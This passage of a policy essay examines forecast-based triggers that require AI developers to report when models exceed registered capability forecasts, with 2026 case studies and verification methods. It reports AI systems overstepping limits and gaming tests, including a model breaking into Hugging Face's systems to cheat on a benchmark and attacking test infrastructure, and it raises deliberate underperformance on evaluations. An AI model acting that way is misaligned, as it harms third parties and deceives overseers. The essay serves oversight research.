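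The developer must file the formula beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could explain away any result by pointing to an input that had changed. Barnett and Thiergart list compute, data quality, architecture, training setups and other algorithmic changes as inputs. They think evaluators may be able to track these, especially if the law requires developers to report them honestly. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds improvements from outside the model, such as more computing power per answer and better surrounding systems, and calls for forecasts of how much these raise performance. The filed formula should therefore cover these too.

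Even a minor setting can matter. In the small-model experiments, halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, made the delay between the early structure and the ability 2.27 times as long. The rule of 825 to 1,125 steps no longer worked, but a proportional rule did, because it described how the result depended on the training plan. Across 80 runs with varied settings, the warning came about 84% of the way to the ability, and the rule held in all five runs of a further test.

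A developer may also learn more without changing anything. Suppose a saved version of the model does unusually well halfway through training, and the developer raises its forecast from 40% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The alarm based on the new forecast is at 64.3%. A final score of 58% would beat the original forecast by 18 points but the revised one by only 3, which is too little to trigger the new alarm.

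Comparing the result only with the revised forecast would hide surprises, because a forecast that developers keep updating with results from the run will rarely be far from the final one. Statisticians have a similar problem when they use the same data both to fit a model and to check it. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, showed that a common measure of surprise calculated this way can't be read like an ordinary p-value, because a reported 1% doesn't necessarily mean a 1% chance. They correct this with a second round of simulation.

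The simplest answer is to keep the original baseline and treat a revision as a possible surprise. The new mean of 55% is above the original alarm threshold of 51.6%, so the developer would report the surprise when it revised the forecast. The government would then learn of the problem halfway through the run and could ask for better security before the model was finished.

### Abilities nobody forecast, and models that disappoint

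Suppose the developer files forecasts for hacking and biology, and the finished model is very good at identifying anonymous writers from their prose. Nobody forecast this, so there is no distribution from which to calculate how likely it was. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no method exists to predict whether or when models will be able to cause harm in ways that evaluators haven't considered. The definition may therefore exclude the most dangerous kind of surprise.

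For any harmful ability that the developer's forecast left out, a regulator could set a default baseline of the previous model's performance plus a fixed margin. The developer would then have to report the new skill at identifying writers, assuming the old model had been poor at it. The rule has to be limited to harmful abilities, or developers would also have to report harmless improvements, such as better chess play. It also works only if somebody tests the model for the ability, because otherwise there is no score to compare with the baseline.

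A model can also score far below its forecast. If the forecast is 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a score of 20% is as large a miss as a score of 60%. The definition ignores low scores because an external trigger is supposed to warn of danger, and a weak model is usually less dangerous. Still, the testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, a possibility that Barnett and Thiergart also raise. A sensible rule would require the developer to repeat the test with more effort before anyone accepts the 20%. The miss should also stay on the developer's record, since a developer whose models always fall short is probably forecasting too high.

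### Whether surprise tracks danger

The third premise was that exceeding the forecast is what outsiders need to know about. The argument is that people prepare for the model they expect. A developer that expects a model to solve 40% of the hacking exercises will choose isolation, monitoring and security suited to that level. If the model solves 58%, these may all be too weak, and the developer finds out only once the model exists. With an accurate forecast, it would have had months to prepare.

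That argument doesn't cover a dangerous leap in capability that the developer forecast, like the model that was expected to score 90% and did. The developer may have prepared well, or it may have foreseen the danger and gone ahead anyway. The power companies that the model could attack won't have prepared unless someone told them about the forecast.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin makes the general objection in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, where he argues that society's response should depend on a model's "absolute ability and the trend we're on", not on how far it outperforms other models. If GPT-5.5 turned out to be as good as Mythos, Mythos would look less exceptional, but Wiblin thinks people should then worry more, because dangerous abilities would be spreading faster. Wiblin was comparing models with each other, not with their developers' forecasts, but his reasoning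 applies to forecasts too, since a hospital with vulnerable software is in the same danger whether or not the developer predicted the model's abilities.

That objection is right about abilities that people have already measured. If the government knows that a model scores 90%, learning that the developer expected this adds little to its estimate of the danger. A surprise is more informative about abilities that nobody has measured. Whatever made the model better at hacking than expected, such as a more effective training method, may have made it better at other things too. Suppose a developer's forecasting errors on hacking and biology have a correlation of 0.6. A hacking score of 58% is 3.6 standard deviations above the forecast, so the best guess for biology is 0.6 × 3.6, or about 2.2 standard deviations above its forecast. That would be a good reason to test biology again before trusting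 the old safeguards.

It is unclear how strongly surprises in neighbouring areas are correlated in practice. Apollo's high-effort forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5 were six points too high on software and far too low on hacking, so a surprise in one area does not always mean a similar surprise in a neighbouring one.

The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Outsiders need to know both when a developer has misjudged its model and when a model is dangerous, and a forecast can show only the first. The capability thresholds in companies' own policies serve to identify dangerous models, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes the commitments attached to them as firm. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators set "red lines", where development must stop, and "yellow lines", where it may continue only with extreme caution. According to *The Law of Stop*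 (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed coordinated capability checkpoints across the industry in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

A government could require a report when a model either beats its forecast or crosses a fixed level. If that level were 60%, the government would receive reports on a model that scored 90%, as forecast, and on one that scored 58% against a forecast of 40%. If the level were 50%, the fixed rule alone would cover both models, and the forecast would add reports only on weaker ones, such as a model that scored 45% against a forecast of 20%. The forecast-based rule is therefore most useful for abilities that have no agreed dangerous level, or one so high that a developer could badly underestimate its model long before the model reached it.

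## Cases in which developers misjudged their own models

In four cases from 2026, a model's abilities or a company's pace of progress exceeded what somebody had expected. No registered forecast by the developer is public for any of them, so outsiders can't say for certain whether a forecast-based trigger would have gone off. The weaker evidence they rely on is sometimes an *informal expectation*, a belief inside the company that nobody is known to have written down with a number and a date. More often it is a *trend line* that analysts draw through earlier models' scores, sometimes after the new result is known. The one dated forecast with a stated probability came from people outside the companies.

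### OpenAI's unmonitored model and Astra

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable, unreleased model that OpenAI was not monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the unreleased model could do, as Constantin reports.

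OpenAI gave a different account in its written statement of 18 August. It said that monitoring had concentrated on frontier models in use inside the company and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered all of the other runs in which a model could use tools. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI thought the test was low-risk partly because it underestimated the model. Either way, this was an informal expectation, and OpenAI has published no predicted score for the model.

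The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability was no surprise. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over an entire corporate network in realistic simulations, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which evaluates hacking ability, had seen GPT-5.6 Sol discover unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI had also described a model that was given an impossible hacking challenge by mistake and tried to get into the testing system instead.

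Epoch AI conceded that the details of the incident would have been hard to predict. It was also writing in hindsight, and it cited earlier test results rather than a dated forecast of its own. But those results included GPT-5.6 Sol's, and OpenAI had good reason to expect at least as much from a more capable model. OpenAI knew far more about the unreleased model than Epoch AI did and, by Pachocki's account, still underestimated it, which weakens the case for assuming that the developer's expectation is the best informed.

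The same ability looks surprising against an older baseline. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the previous trend. Suppose that in January a developer extends the trend and registers a forecast that a model due in July will score 40% on the hacking exercises. In June a sister model scores 62%, and in July the new model scores 65%. Anyone who had seen the June result would have expected the July one, but it is 25 points above the registered forecast, so the developer would have to report it.

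This kind of alarm works well when a developer underestimates its model, because a low forecast is easy to exceed. But it might have come too late here. The incident happened during a hacking test, and a regulator would compare the scores from such tests with the forecast, so the alarm could only go off after a test had been scored.

The alarm would also have covered only what the model could do, whereas Epoch AI stressed that the model chose to break in, just to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later simulation of such a test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra, a much better hacker, never did. A forecast of hacking scores would not have predicted that difference.

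OpenAI evaluated Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident, over a few days in early August. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), before the statement of 18 August. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had first treated a model as High, the level below Critical, only in February.

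OpenAI has not published what it expected of Astra before training. It had promised extra safeguards during development for any model it forecast would reach Critical, but when the August results came in, some of the work on Astra did not meet the stricter security standard, and OpenAI had to pause that work. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had not forecast that Astra would reach Critical.

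If OpenAI had registered "below Critical" as its forecast for Astra, the model would have exceeded that forecast when it crossed the Critical threshold, so a fixed rule at that threshold would have worked just as well.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published no forecast of Mythos Preview's hacking ability from before the training run. The public accounts describe a model that already existed. In late March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. An unpublished blog post that Fortune obtained described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it claimed "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. That claim compares the model with earlier ones and doesn't show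 whether Anthropic expected the leap.

Even without a trigger, officials therefore received a warning before release. But Anthropic chose when to give it, and gave it after training the model. Under a forecast-based rule, the first test result above the alarm level would have determined when officials were warned.

Outsiders later used a trend line as the baseline. Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. AISI tested the model directly and reached a compatible but less precise judgement. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over previous models in a field that was already improving rapidly.

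Some of Epoch AI's best evidence comes from benchmarks that Anthropic could not have used in a forecast before training. Much of the measured jump comes from a few benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out after people had begun comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Anthropic could have used Cybench, but it proved too easy for the model. One solution would be to forecast how far the new model will outperform the previous one, then test both on the hardest suitable benchmark available.

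The regulator would also have to specify which version of the model to test. Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview: an early internal checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Some of the public argument about whether the model was exceptional arose because people were discussing different versions. A government that tested only the early checkpoint might have found a result within the forecast and not learned that the later version exceeded it.

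Forecasts of "hacking" ability should also separate *exploit development*, turning a known flaw into a working attack, from *vulnerability discovery*, finding the flaws. Epoch AI found a clear jump in the first but was much less sure about the second. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched.

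If Anthropic had forecast the number of vulnerabilities its partners would find, the extra spending alone could have pushed the count high enough to register as a surprise. A forecast of the model's success at building exploits, with a fixed budget per attempt, would have been a better test of the model.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the company attributed the result to more compute and organisational investment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a finding. The baseline here was a trend line, and Google DeepMind has published no score that it predicted for Argon before training.

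If extra compute explains the result, Argon may have beaten the trend without beating its developers' expectations. Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year, and a developer plans a model for a year after its last one. The training run will use more compute than usual, which the developer's formula predicts will add 5 points, so the forecast is a gain of 17. A model that gains 17 points is above the trend but triggers no alarm, because it matches the forecast.

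Google's leaders knew that the run would be unusual. *Nothing is on Fire at Google* (Dias, 2026) notes that chief executive Sundar Pichai mentioned Gemini 4 and "our most ambitious pre-training run yet" when discussing the second quarter's results. His remark expressed an informal public expectation about the size of the run but did not predict the score.

Organisational investment is harder to assess. A developer can enter planned compute in a formula before the run, but nobody knows in advance how many index points better organisation will add, so a developer could cite it afterwards to explain almost any score.

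In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, gave a second explanation. He told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the company's recent gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). This may not contradict the October report, because AI can take over parts of the research without greatly speeding up the whole, and because the interview covered four Gemini 4 models released over five weeks. But the two explanations have very different implications for a government. If Google DeepMind had registered a formula before the run, officials could have checked whether compute accounted for all of the gain or left a large part of it unexplained.

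The size of the jump also depends on which model Argon is compared with. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 on the firm's index. That was 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous non-Flash model, which was released more than seven months earlier. It was 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of that 23-point gap exists because Google held back a model in between. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and had not released it by late September. Dias cites a Bloomberg report that the model was worse at coding than Google wanted, and that new training data had not fixed the problem. A trend line through public releases leaves out models like this one, so the next successful model looks like a bigger leap to outsiders than to the developer.

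Gemini 3.5 Pro missed a goal, but not necessarily a forecast. A company can set its researchers a target of 70% while privately expecting 55%. If it filed such targets with a government as forecasts, its models would seldom exceed them.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The last case concerns a series of models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Chinese news site iFeng reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the index's annual gain had risen from about 15 points to about 29.

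The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other reasonable choices, such as different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice the old rate, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

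All these figures use Anthropic's past rate of progress as the baseline. Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which requires the pace to double, depends partly on the same baseline. If the historical rate is 15 points a year, the threshold is at least 30, and METR's central estimate is one point short. METR's other methods give estimates ranging from far below the threshold to far above it, so the choice of method could determine whether the threshold is met.

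In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic has not published the rate it expected. They also can't easily check METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

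Anthropic may have underestimated its own pace for some time. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey and thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to iFeng, METR also thought the August report understated the speed-up at the time. Both risk reports assessed existing models, so they can't serve as registered forecasts of the faster pace.

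In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, an outside group that forecasts AI progress, calculated that METR's findings implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI gives about the same figure, since 0.8 × 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a chance of under 4% that the factor would be at least 1.7 in November 2026.

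This counts as a surprise at a threshold of 5%. At the 1% threshold used in the hacking example, it's unclear whether it counts, because the chance was described only as "under 4%". The result is also less reliable than a test score because it depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI. The forecasters worked outside Anthropic, so their surprise doesn't show that the company was surprised.

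They nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. Before the METR report, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A result can therefore change people's plans even if it wouldn't meet a strict definition of surprise.

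A faster rise on an index may still exaggerate how much more models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

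Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings can be right. But a company's models could far exceed its forecast on an index while becoming only slightly more useful for research. A government that wanted warning of faster AI research would also need the company to forecast how its models will perform on its own research tasks.

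## What outsiders can see and check

A developer announces that its model scored 47% on the hacking exercises. It had forecast 40% with a ten-point margin, so it has nothing to report. Before accepting this, an outsider would need to know four things:

- the forecast existed before the result
- the company used the same forecast for its own planning
- the training run used the compute, data and methods that the forecast assumed
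- the final test drew out the model's full ability

If any of these is false, there may have been a surprise that the announcement doesn't show. The company might have written down the 40% forecast after the test, or planned its security around a private forecast of 25%. It might have used only a third of the planned compute, which would make 47% a surprisingly high score. Or its testers might have stopped at 47% when another month of work would have raised the score to 65%.

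OpenAI documented its GPT-4 predictions unusually well, but they leave most of this open. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety, and drew its charts on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. Let C₀ be GPT-4's actual compute and x a model's position on that scale, so that C = C₀x. The loss formula L = aC^b + c then becomes

L = (aC₀^b)x^b + c

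A reader can estimate b, c and the product aC₀^b from the chart, but not C₀ itself, because the same curve would fit a run of 10²⁴ operations or one of 10²⁶.

This matters if the developer changes its plan. In the invented coding example, with α = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the forecast for the full run was 61%. If the developer had first planned to use a third of that compute, its forecast would have been 54%. It could then have tripled the compute, labelled the larger run 1 and presented 61% as its forecast, and the chart would not have shown the change. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but readers have to rely on the company's word.

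OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat that test. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could run HumanEval, which is public, but outsiders don't have the small models used to make the forecast. OpenAI planned to give further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing secrecy against openness. Someone with the compute figures could have checked the forecast's inputs without publishing them.

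### A hash published before the run

A developer can use a *cryptographic hash function* to prove that a forecast is old without having shown it to anyone when it was made. The function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters (64 for SHA-256, a common one). Changing a single digit in the document produces a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two documents with the same string or to work back from the string to the document.

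Cryptographers call the procedure *commit and reveal*. Before the run, the developer writes its forecast, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the resulting hash. After the test, it publishes the forecast and the random number, and anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches. Without the random number, rivals could work out a forecast that was only a whole-number percentage in a standard format by hashing all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matched.

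A match proves that the document existed when the developer published the string and hasn't changed since, but not that training hadn't started by then. A developer could start training in January, look at some early results, publish its string in March and claim an April start, so outsiders also need independent evidence of the dates.

A developer can also cheat by committing to several forecasts and revealing only one. Suppose it publishes 11 strings in different places, for forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Whatever the model scores, one of those forecasts will be within five points. By revealing only that one, the developer never has to report and looks like an excellent forecaster, whereas a developer that always filed a single forecast of 100% would soon have a poor record.

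A regulator could prevent this by keeping a public register that accepts one string per training run and sets a date by which the developer must reveal the forecast. The regulator would have to treat a missing forecast as a surprise, or a developer with an embarrassing result could claim to have lost the random number. The register would also need to identify each run, for example by its cluster and dates. Otherwise, a developer could register ten runs, carry out one and decide afterwards which entry to match it with.

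If the developer hashed each part of the forecast separately, it could reveal the predicted score to the public and the planned compute only to a regulator. But no hashing scheme would let outsiders check whether anyone at the company believed the predicted score.

### Deposit with a regulator

The developer could give a regulator the forecast itself. The regulator would record the date, refuse a second forecast for the same run, and ask about anything vague, such as which tools the testers may use, while test results couldn't yet influence the answer. It could also start preparing for the model, which it couldn't do with only a hash of the forecast. The public would have to trust the regulator to keep the record intact, but would need less trust if the developer also published a hash of the document.

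A more cautious version keeps the forecast sealed until the test result arrives. Officials then can't leak a number they haven't seen, but they also lose the early warning.

The regulator would have to look at documents written for other purposes to find out whether the company used the filed forecast internally. If a company files a forecast of 70% but builds its safety case for a model that scores 40%, its staff are relying on a lower forecast than the one it filed. Security plans, test schedules and board briefings could reveal the same kind of mismatch.

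A company's public statements can differ from its internal ones even when neither are false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic publicly described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. These are estimates of the current pace, not forecasts of a model's score, but a filed forecast could lose its uncertainty in the same way. Regulators should therefore ask for the internal document rather than a summary written for them.

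### Checking the forecast against compute, dates and data

Belfield suggests comparing the expected capability with the length of the run, the compute and the size of the dataset. Scaling laws imply that these should be in proportion. If they are, outsiders can have more confidence in all four, and if they aren't, outsiders know what to ask about.

Outsiders can check some of this with simple arithmetic. Total compute is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the developer had declared 10²⁶, that would account for only about 30 of those days, and a regulator should ask how the cluster was used for the rest.

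Outsiders can also check whether a developer's reported dataset size is consistent with its reported compute. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3 model, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A company that reported the same model size and compute but a tenth of the data would have to explain how it had used so much compute.

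Figures that agree with one another can still be false, since a developer that understates its compute can understate its data to match. Predicting capability from compute is also imprecise. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted agents' past benchmark scores from pre-training compute, their typical error was about 12 points. A government whose own estimate was 40% would have no grounds for rejecting a filed forecast of 50%, though it could question one of 90%. It would also need to know the developer's plans for reinforcement learning and tools, because it could infer little about either from the pre-training inputs.

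### OpenAI's perplexity history

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its internal perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. The figures cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus one internal model, and Raschka (2026) reproduces the chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. OpenAI tested each *base model*, the model after pre-training, on code it had kept out of the training data.

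The figure for the internal model is the most useful part for an early-warning system, because outsiders can use it to learn something about a model they can't yet test. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better guide for pacing AI development than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this view and agrees that the measure is valuable, but notes that it omits post-training, which is at least half of the picture.

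Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone who had used the perplexity curve to forecast GPT-5.2's abilities would have expected a model about as capable as GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

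In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates the size of the omission for reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that frontier gained 14 points in a year, models with no improvement in perplexity would still gain about seven. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

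Perplexity is also hard to compare across models because it depends on how a model splits text into fragments. Suppose two models give a passage of code the same total probability, with a negative natural logarithm of 80. If the first splits the passage into 100 fragments and the second into 80, their losses per fragment are 0.8 and 1.0, and their perplexities are about 2.2 and 2.7. The second looks worse, although both predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference. OpenAI changed its splitting method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but can't rule it out, since OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test text.

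To make a forecast rather than report past perplexities, OpenAI could publish the perplexity it expects of its next model before training starts. Outsiders could then compare that number with the result, but they would still have to work out which abilities go with it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

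### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders embedded at the company could check more than anyone relying on published figures. They could look up the dated forecast, compare it with the safety case, read the compute records and rerun the final test. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

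Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information, such as details of compute and training, is too commercially sensitive to publish or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gives it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can share. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators moved into the company and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there assessing the pace of research. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data that included training compute, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

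Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that assessment, and it redacted heavily. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

A check on forecasts might still work fairly well under such terms. An assessor can state a high-level conclusion such as "The model exceeded its registered forecast by more than the agreed margin" without giving the score, the compute or the training method. But that conclusion is also non-public information, so Anthropic's right to redact could cover it unless the contract exempted that sentence in advance.

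In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

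Gyges wrote in September. In November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, so it was willing to disagree with its host in public. That partly addresses the worry about independence but not the point about authority, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement as soon as the findings become awkward.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

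Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' unedited reasoning and the safety case documentation, where a forecast used in planning would probably appear. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

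Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so if one of them turned out to be far better at hacking than its developers expected, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but isn't a government, so an external trigger would require the findings to go to someone else as well.

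*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms under which Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team privately expected 40%, while the company filed a forecast of 70%. If Apollo found no document to confirm this and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

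*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but an assessor who found an unreported surprise would need a separate right to tell the government immediately.

None of the four assignments at OpenAI calls for comparing a model's capabilities with a forecast. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR's assignment comes closest to what a forecast check would need, because METR can sample from saved versions of the model and run its own experiments to draw out behaviour. With the same access, assessors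 could repeat the hacking exercises with better tools and check whether the developer had stopped too early.

### What secrecy protects

Besides the burden of paperwork, Belfield considers two objections to sharing information before training: commercial secrecy and security. A competitor that knows when a training run will end can guess the release date and try to release its own model first. It can also estimate the run's cost from compute figures. A forecast published with its inputs reveals more. If a company expects to score 65% on the hacking exercises using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its rivals would need 6 × 10²⁶ for the same score, they learn that the company has found a threefold gain in efficiency.

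Belfield replies that the Seoul commitments let companies withhold information from the public only if the harm is disproportionate to the benefit to society. Schools, employment services and many others could use a public forecast to prepare, so a commercial cost alone doesn't justify withholding one. If details are too sensitive to publish, a company can give them to its home government alone. Belfield also thinks that giving information to the public or a government should raise no competition law concerns, unlike passing it privately to selected rivals.

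The companies' behaviour suggests that disclosure has a real but tolerable downside. Pachocki acknowledged that the perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but published them anyway because shared safety measures were urgent. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding such information serves a commercial interest, but it can also serve safety, because a published training method could help every developer build dangerous models sooner.

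Security is harder to weigh against openness, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model's weights would help a thief. Belfield proposes that the company state publicly whether its security meets its commitments and tell only trusted governments which measures it uses. The same split suits forecasts. The company can publish the hash and, later, the result, and give only the regulator the compute figures, the training plan and the small models' scores.

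### Passing the information to other governments

Once a developer has told its own government about a surprise, that government has to decide whether to tell anyone else. Suppose American officials learn that a model scored 65% on the hacking exercises when its developer had forecast 40%. An ally whose power companies use the same software as American ones would want time to fix that software, and would probably share its own warnings in return. But telling the ally would reveal how far ahead an American company is, and each new recipient could leak the information. A rule that only requires developers to tell their home government leaves this choice entirely to that government.

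The foreign government would also have trouble checking what it heard. It can test a released model and verify a hash itself. It can learn something about the largest data centres from satellite data, which Belfield notes often reveal gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant. It may also be able to get electricity records if the cluster is on its territory. None of this shows how the company divided its chips among one training run, other experiments and serving customers. The government also can't test a model that the company keeps in-house, or find out which forecast the staff used.

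Depositing forecasts with a regulator works well at home but is weak evidence abroad, because a foreign government has to trust both the company and the regulator, and they may share an interest in misleading it. It would be just as suspicious of assessors chosen by the company. It would have more reason to believe inspectors appointed by both states, but those inspectors would need access to the most valuable training runs in the developer's home country.

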